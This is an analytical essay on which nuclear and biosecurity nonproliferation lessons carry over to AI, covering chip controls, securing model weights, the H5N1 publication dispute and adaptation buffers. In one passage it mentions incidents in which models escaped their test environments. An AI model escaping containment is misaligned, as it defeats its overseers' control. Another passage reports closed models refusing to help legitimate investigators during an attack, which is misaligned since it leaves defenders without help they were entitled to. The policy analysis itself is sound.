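Better models may already have weakened one of these obstacles. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity group SecureBio, working with RAND, re-examined the chatbot conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. They found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so the participants' clumsiness was not the only reason they failed. Overall, the advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

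That makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice could do with a late-2026 model. But the new analysis measured the advice, not what people did with it. The trial showed how large that gap can be, because chatbots that did well on written biology tests made little difference in the lab. Only repeating the trial with current models would show whether they help novices more.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience ever offered much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results give some support to both this view and its opposite, since five of the people working without AI finished the tasks and 71 did not.

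There is also evidence that the leading models still lack judgement about experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. A trained biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. The test is small, with one attempt per task, and comes from a start-up. Its results fit the view that AI helps experts more than beginners.

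Automated laboratories could remove the need for skilled manual work. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein by about 40 per cent. According to Hindustan Times, people still had to keep the laboratory running. The same article describes AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and may lead to new treatments.

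For now, an automated laboratory replaces one obstacle with another, because it belongs to a company that can check its customers and refuse a job, as a DNA supplier can. That would change if the equipment became cheap enough for anyone to own, and benchtop DNA synthesisers are an early example. The new American policy deals with them by building the check into the machine, which works only if the owner cannot switch it off.

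Robots might also make centrifuge parts, and Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that AI combined with 3D printing could shorten a nuclear programme and make it harder to detect. Neither would help a group with no uranium to enrich. If the physical obstacles weaken, those in biology will probably weaken first, because its materials are cheaper and its equipment has many lawful buyers.

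## Which lessons of dual-use control survive without a material chokepoint?

If a government fears that a leaked AI model will help someone build a nuclear bomb, it can still guard the uranium. Hacking and fraud require no comparable material that it could guard. The lessons for AI therefore depend on which nuclear policies worked because of the material and which would have worked without it. Specialists disagree about whether the nuclear record is the right place to look for such lessons.

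### The dispute over the nuclear model

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the best-known case for the nuclear model. To keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states, they propose that governments track high-end chips much as they track fissile material, that developers protect weights and other sensitive information from theft, and that AI systems detect and refuse malicious use. They compare these built-in protections to the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. They also expect the great powers to deter one another from racing for a decisive lead.

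Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nonproliferation model for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is a weapon. They also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium, because smugglers move chips and other countries may learn to make them. Even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, they add, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They describe the nonproliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get without them.

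Their account of nuclear scarcity is too simple. They call plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals", but both are manufactured. Natural uranium is fairly common, but few countries had the industry to process it. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, that industry has spread, so the nuclear chokepoint was temporary too, although it has lasted for decades and the chip chokepoint may last only years. Their point about gradual value also has exceptions, because a model's general usefulness may grow smoothly while one dangerous skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, appears within a single generation of models.

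Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies work well when everyone concerned wants to belong, as airlines do because they want permission to land. They could make ordinary AI products safer, but a criminal with a stolen model has no reason to follow a standard.

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, argues that the nuclear order gets too much credit, because superpower pressure and the cost of a programme often restrained states more than international institutions did. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report on the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, unlike the materials for a bomb.

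Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks the same month, finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to deploy a model that might harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons therefore wants binding oversight of every company and thinks protecting the public may require delaying deployment.

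The two sides are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country time, and ask how it should use that time. Gibbons also wants time, so that the US government can address the threats. Hendrycks and his colleagues would accept a world in which several states have advanced AI, as long as terrorists don't. So the two sides still disagree about how long controls last and whom they can keep out. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, had already suggested that the nuclear analogy captures some things and misses others. We can find out which by examining the nuclear lessons one at a time.

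### Control the scarce input

Control of fissile material worked because every bomb uses up new material and knowledge cannot replace it. Chips meet this condition only during training, and less fully each year as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

Controls on AI chips also give countries a stronger incentive to develop substitutes than controls on uranium did. A country that cannot buy chips wants them for its banks and factories as well as its army, so its companies can make money by developing their own. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that if free models do most of what businesses, criminals and armies need, states have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

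*Small models, big threats* (2026) makes a related objection, that compute is an increasingly poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and suggests that regulators evaluate what models can do. Such tests are a sensible addition to limits on chips but cannot replace them, because tests need a finished or nearly finished model. The main advantage of limiting chips is that the limit applies before the dangerous weights exist.

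Nuclear nonproliferation also took a large enforcement effort. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* includes the IAEA, the NPT, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation in that effort, and adds that nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Controlling AI would take a similar effort from governments, with a weaker bottleneck to rely on.

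This lesson holds in part. Chip controls can limit who trains the largest models for some years, but they can't stop a group with modest resources from running a model that has already leaked.

### Count and inspect stocks

IAEA accounts work because a theft of uranium leaves a gap, and copying a weights file leaves none.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat counting and capping AI as a category error. They are right about weights, but chips are a closer call because arms control has often counted something other than the weapon itself. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could detect silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Counting data centers would be a similar but worse compromise, because data centers, unlike missile silos, have many purposes.

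The more ambitious nuclear-style proposals depend on this kind of counting. According to Minval, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement modelled on the NPT under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours an expert body that could inspect and verify as the IAEA does. Either arrangement could track chips, but neither could certify that no other copy of a model exists.

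Inspectors can partly keep track of chips by counting them, but this doesn't work for weights. They might still usefully check how a developer guards its weights, which is closer to a bank inspection than to material accountancy.

### Guard what exists

American officials use "surety" to mean keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Soldiers guard the weapons, and since the 1960s many of the weapons have had locks that prevent anyone without the code from detonating them.

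Gibbons contrasts surety with an AI industry whose business model relies on rapid, widespread use, and says companies do not strictly guard their models against bad actors. This conflates access to a model's answers, which a company can sell to millions of people, with possession of its weights. Still, she is right that commercial use works against security, because a company has to keep a popular model's weights decrypted on many machines. A warhead can stay locked for decades, and encryption can protect stored weights in a similar way, but the developer has to decrypt them whenever somebody uses the model.

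This lesson applies only when the owner wants to keep the thing and can shut it away without giving up too much. A developer that studies a dangerous model without selling it can meet that condition more easily than a company with customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below RAND's security level 3, as reported, current protection may fall well short of what such a model needs.

This lesson holds, and governments should probably put more effort into it than into any other on the list.

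### Give wide access only to a safer version

After Atoms for Peace, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors to dozens of countries, and many of the reactors ran on highly enriched uranium. Researchers liked the fuel because a small core could produce an intense stream of neutrons, which they used to study materials and make medical isotopes. But the reactors were often at universities, and their fuel could be used in a bomb.

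In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel enriched below 20 per cent. Fuel at 19.75 per cent needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel at 93 per cent to contain the same amount of uranium-235, and the fuel plates could not grow much without a redesign of the reactor. Engineers therefore developed denser uranium compounds. The added uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons, so a converted reactor may perform slightly worse. More than 100 reactors and isotope plants have now converted or closed. A few of the most powerful research reactors, several of them American, still use highly enriched fuel because converting them requires even denser fuel.

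The safer fuel is closer to bomb material than it looks. By the formula used earlier for separative work, a kilogram of 20 per cent uranium takes about 38.3 SWU to make from natural uranium, and a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 4.55 kilograms of it:

4.55 × 38.3 SWU = about 174 SWU

The full job takes 193 SWU, so 90 per cent of the work is already done. Conversion protects against thieves because they have no enrichment plant to do the rest, but it protects much less against a government that owns centrifuges.

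Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel succeeded because most scientists lost little by it and because undoing it takes equipment that few people have. The United States and Russia also took back much of the highly enriched fuel that Washington and Moscow had supplied to other countries, and each return reduced the amount that thieves could reach.

AI developers can meet the first of these requirements for many abilities, since most customers do not want help with pathogens. They can meet the second for a closed model because customers cannot alter it, although rivals may still distill some of its ability. For an open-weight model, trained-in refusals are as weak a safeguard as denaturing plutonium, and data filtering is the only method in the earlier evidence that made the missing ability at all laborious to restore. A government that shipped the wrong fuel in 1960 had decades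 to recover it, but a developer cannot recall published weights, so releasing a safer version after a dangerous one gains nothing.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. It works best where a dangerous ability can be separated from the useful ones, as in parts of biology, and worst in programming. Like the remaining high-performance reactors, a small group of AI users needs the stronger product and accepts tighter security in return. Anthropic follows this pattern by limiting Mythos to vetted partners and selling Fable to everyone else.

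### Permit research and restrict its publication

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but seldom passed from one person to another. Fouchier's team altered a strain and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread by itself, with as few as five changes to its proteins. Kawaoka's team combined an H5 surface protein that had four changes with the other genes of the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

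Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists with a legitimate need, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds, would get the full text. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

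The plan to restrict the papers failed within months, mostly because nobody had a way to share the details with some people and keep them from others. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in every country, and American freedom-of-information and export laws were obstacles. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that partial publication was impractical and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full, in May and June. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, and he applied for one under protest.

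By the time the board reviewed the papers, the work was finished, Fouchier had described it at a conference, and journals and reviewers had copies of the manuscripts. Review at publication could decide little except how widely the details would spread. American policy afterwards moved towards earlier decisions. The government adopted rules for reviewing risky research on listed pathogens before and during a project, and from October 2014 to December 2017 it paused funding for certain experiments that could make the flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

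The H5N1 case suggests that sharing findings while withholding dangerous details has a better chance of working for AI weights than it had for the flu papers. A developer can describe what a model did without giving readers the means to reproduce it, whereas the five H5N1 mutations can be listed in a sentence. The developer can also give outside researchers supervised access through an interface, which is the selective sharing that officials could not arrange in 2012. Papers about training methods are harder to control because people can read, remember and repeat the ideas in them. Once such a paper circulates, restricting it works no better than restricting the flu papers.

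The virus itself is a closer parallel to weights than either paper, because it copies itself and an escape could not be undone. Critics of the experiments worried about a laboratory accident at least as much as about publication, and restricting publication did nothing to prevent an accident. A developer that trains a dangerous model for study has the same problem. The lesson holds in part, and it depends entirely on the lesson about guarding.

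### Reduce demand through bargains and norms

Most states that could have built the bomb decided against it, and the Foreign Affairs essay explains why. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes after the United States pressed them hard, offering defence guarantees and access to markets and threatening to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland decided against the bomb because of its cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and turned to regional cooperation. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build it anyway. Even among the nuclear powers, China and France did not join the NPT until 1992.

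These bargains worked because states usually wanted the bomb for security, which a powerful ally could provide instead. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an offer of reliable access to a strong hosted model in return for not building or publishing dangerous ones. Many governments could accept that, but the American order that took Fable offline for 18 days showed that a supplier can withdraw access overnight, which makes the offer less attractive. Companies want capable AI for ordinary business, so a security guarantee would not reduce their demand for it.

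A narrower bargain about release looks more plausible, because few organisations can train the strongest models, but it would be fragile. North Korea got bombs for itself when it broke with the NPT, whereas a developer that broke an agreement on release would give the model to everyone, including people in countries that had kept the agreement.

Shared fear of third parties might support such a bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed IAEA inspections at the height of their rivalry because neither wanted more nuclear states. China and the United States might similarly want to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. American and Chinese experts have met since October 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects their essays on whether the two countries could coordinate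 against such misuse. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) think governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. That order makes sense for release, since a government can hardly promise that its companies will hold back a model if no law requires them to.

Norms need public support as well, and the nuclear norm developed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Foreign Affairs essay notes that AI has had no comparable event. This summer's incidents, in which models got out of their test environments, were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. The lesson about norms therefore fails for AI as a whole, and at best it might hold for agreements on releasing particular dangerous models.

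### Buy time

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that controls are mainly useful for delay. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from a line of reasoning common among people who worry about AI safety. They reason that AI keeps improving at programming and science, and that at some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. In their view, enough people would do such things that letting the technology spread is too dangerous, so governments must prevent it.

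Toner accepts much of the danger but rejects the conclusion. The first developer to reach an ability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls steadily. To keep the ability from everyone, a government would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of ordinary computer users, which is why she calls her own strategy less authoritarian. She proposes that society build defences during "adaptation buffers", which *Helen Toner*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, defines as the periods between the first demonstration of an ability and its becoming widely accessible.

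The length of the buffer depends on whether a small group has to train its own model or can download one. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the compute needed for the same result halves every eight months, the central estimate for language models given earlier. After about 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years, the run would cost $1 million. That would be a useful buffer, but the group doesn't have to train a model if a richer developer publishes an equivalent one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones, down from six to ten months in evaluations run between January and September 2025.

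Whether months are enough depends on the defence:

undefended period = time needed to build the defence − length of the buffer

A six-month buffer could leave no undefended period for many software flaws, because companies can repair them in less time once someone tells them where to look. But American rules on screening DNA orders will take 29 months to go from the executive order of May 2025 to full effect in October 2027, so the same buffer would leave 23 months uncovered. International institutions take even longer. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, by a historian of the IAEA, notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after 1945. It also describes governments competing over who would write the rules, a process that is unlikely to go faster for AI.

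Delay is useful if people start work on defences at once or have already started, but it is wasted if they wait until the next model arrives. *Beyond the Binary* describes the current stage of open-weight development as a narrow window in which societies can still prepare deliberately because threats remain limited. Bengio and colleagues' examples of such work include strengthening critical infrastructure, building tools to detect AI-generated content, and giving institutions the capacity to respond to new threats.

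*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread. Like Toner, Bernardi and colleagues argue that limiting spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They present adaptation as a complement to controls. The arithmetic above supports this, because controls allow more time to adapt but would mostly postpone the harm without adaptation.

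A developer that never releases a dangerous model it has built can lengthen the buffer only for that model. If it also keeps the ability secret, hospitals and software companies have no reason to prepare, and they learn of the danger when a rival publishes something similar. Announcing the ability shows rivals that it is possible, but they are probably only months behind anyway, so giving early warning to the people who can repair the damage looks worth that risk. Toner's approach passes the test in part, because it works for quick defences but works for slow ones only if governments begin before the ability appears.

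### What withholding costs defenders

Delay also holds back people who would use the model for good. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem in July 2026, when closed models refused to help them and they ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on their own machines instead. A list of approved users might have solved the problem, but investigators would not want to apply for approval during an attack. If no strong open model had been available, Hugging Face would have had to investigate without a strong model's help.

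*Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this point formally. Its main variables are the rates at which attackers and defenders find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and the difference between those rates matters most. Suppose a state's hackers have an even chance each month of finding a substitute, by theft, distillation or some other route, so they wait two months on average. A small hospital with no specialists and little money, which also has to obey the law, might have a one in ten chance each month and wait ten months on average. Withholding the model then leaves the hospital facing better-equipped attackers for about eight months. If the attackers are amateurs and the defenders are well funded, withholding gives the defenders the advantage instead.

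Nobody knows how quickly groups can put substitutes to work or how quickly costs are falling. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* warns that the four-to-seven-month gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a group needs to put a substitute to work, which may be much more or much less time. The evidence on falling costs is also weaker than it looks, because the AI Security Institute estimated them from suppliers' advertised prices without running the open models through those suppliers.

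Tse and colleagues count the benefit to defenders in their method for deciding when an open release is too dangerous. They weigh the exposure a release creates against society's capacity to absorb harm, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable elsewhere. But people anywhere can use released weights. A Chinese developer may judge that its own country can cope, while people in countries with weaker hospitals and older computers will face the same attackers. Z.AI, which helped write the method, sells models whose weights it publishes, so it has an interest in a test that counts the benefits of open release.

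Restrictions also concentrate power. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, their executives decide who may use them for defense, which is a version of Gibbons's worry about single individuals. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights particularly help people with fewer resources. Government control of access moves the decision to the government without spreading it more widely, as the unpublished list of approved GPT-5.6 customers showed. Open release spreads the power, but to attackers as well, and nobody can reverse the release if it turns out badly.

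These objections are strongest for hacking, where attackers and defenders need almost the same skills, although Amodei's reply that open weights may hinder protection is still serious there. They are weak for pathogen design, because few people need that ability to protect themselves and vaccines take far longer than a few months to make. A sensible rule would therefore vary with the danger. For hacking, a developer could withhold the weights briefly while giving access to a wide range of defenders under published criteria, with an emergency route for victims of an attack. For pathogens, it could withhold the weights for much longer, and the public would lose little.

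### The verdicts

| Lesson | Precedent | Condition it relied on | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the scarce input | Fissile material, and suppliers' controls on enrichment equipment | Every weapon uses up more of the input, and nothing can replace it | Holds in part: chips limit large training runs for some years, but not copies of a finished model |
| Count and inspect stocks | IAEA material accountancy | Removing something leaves a gap | Fails for weights, holds in part for chips |
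| Guard what exists | Protection of warheads and nuclear material | The owner can keep it locked away and limit who touches it | Holds, and matters more because secrecy has no second barrier behind it |
| Give wide access only to a safer version | Research reactors converted to fuel below 20 per cent | Users lose little, and few people can restore the dangerous version | Holds in part: for closed models, and for open ones only where the dangerous ability is hard to restore |
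| Permit research and restrict its publication | The H5N1 papers, where the restriction collapsed | Somebody can share the details selectively | Holds in part: for weights that stay secure, but not for methods that fit in a paper |
| Reduce demand through bargains and norms | Defence guarantees, the NPT and the norm against the bomb | Most states could do without the weapon | Fails for AI in general, though agreements on dangerous releases may be possible |
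| Buy time | Export controls and the decades they gave diplomacy | The delay lasts long enough to build defences | Holds in part: for defences that take months, or that somebody started early |
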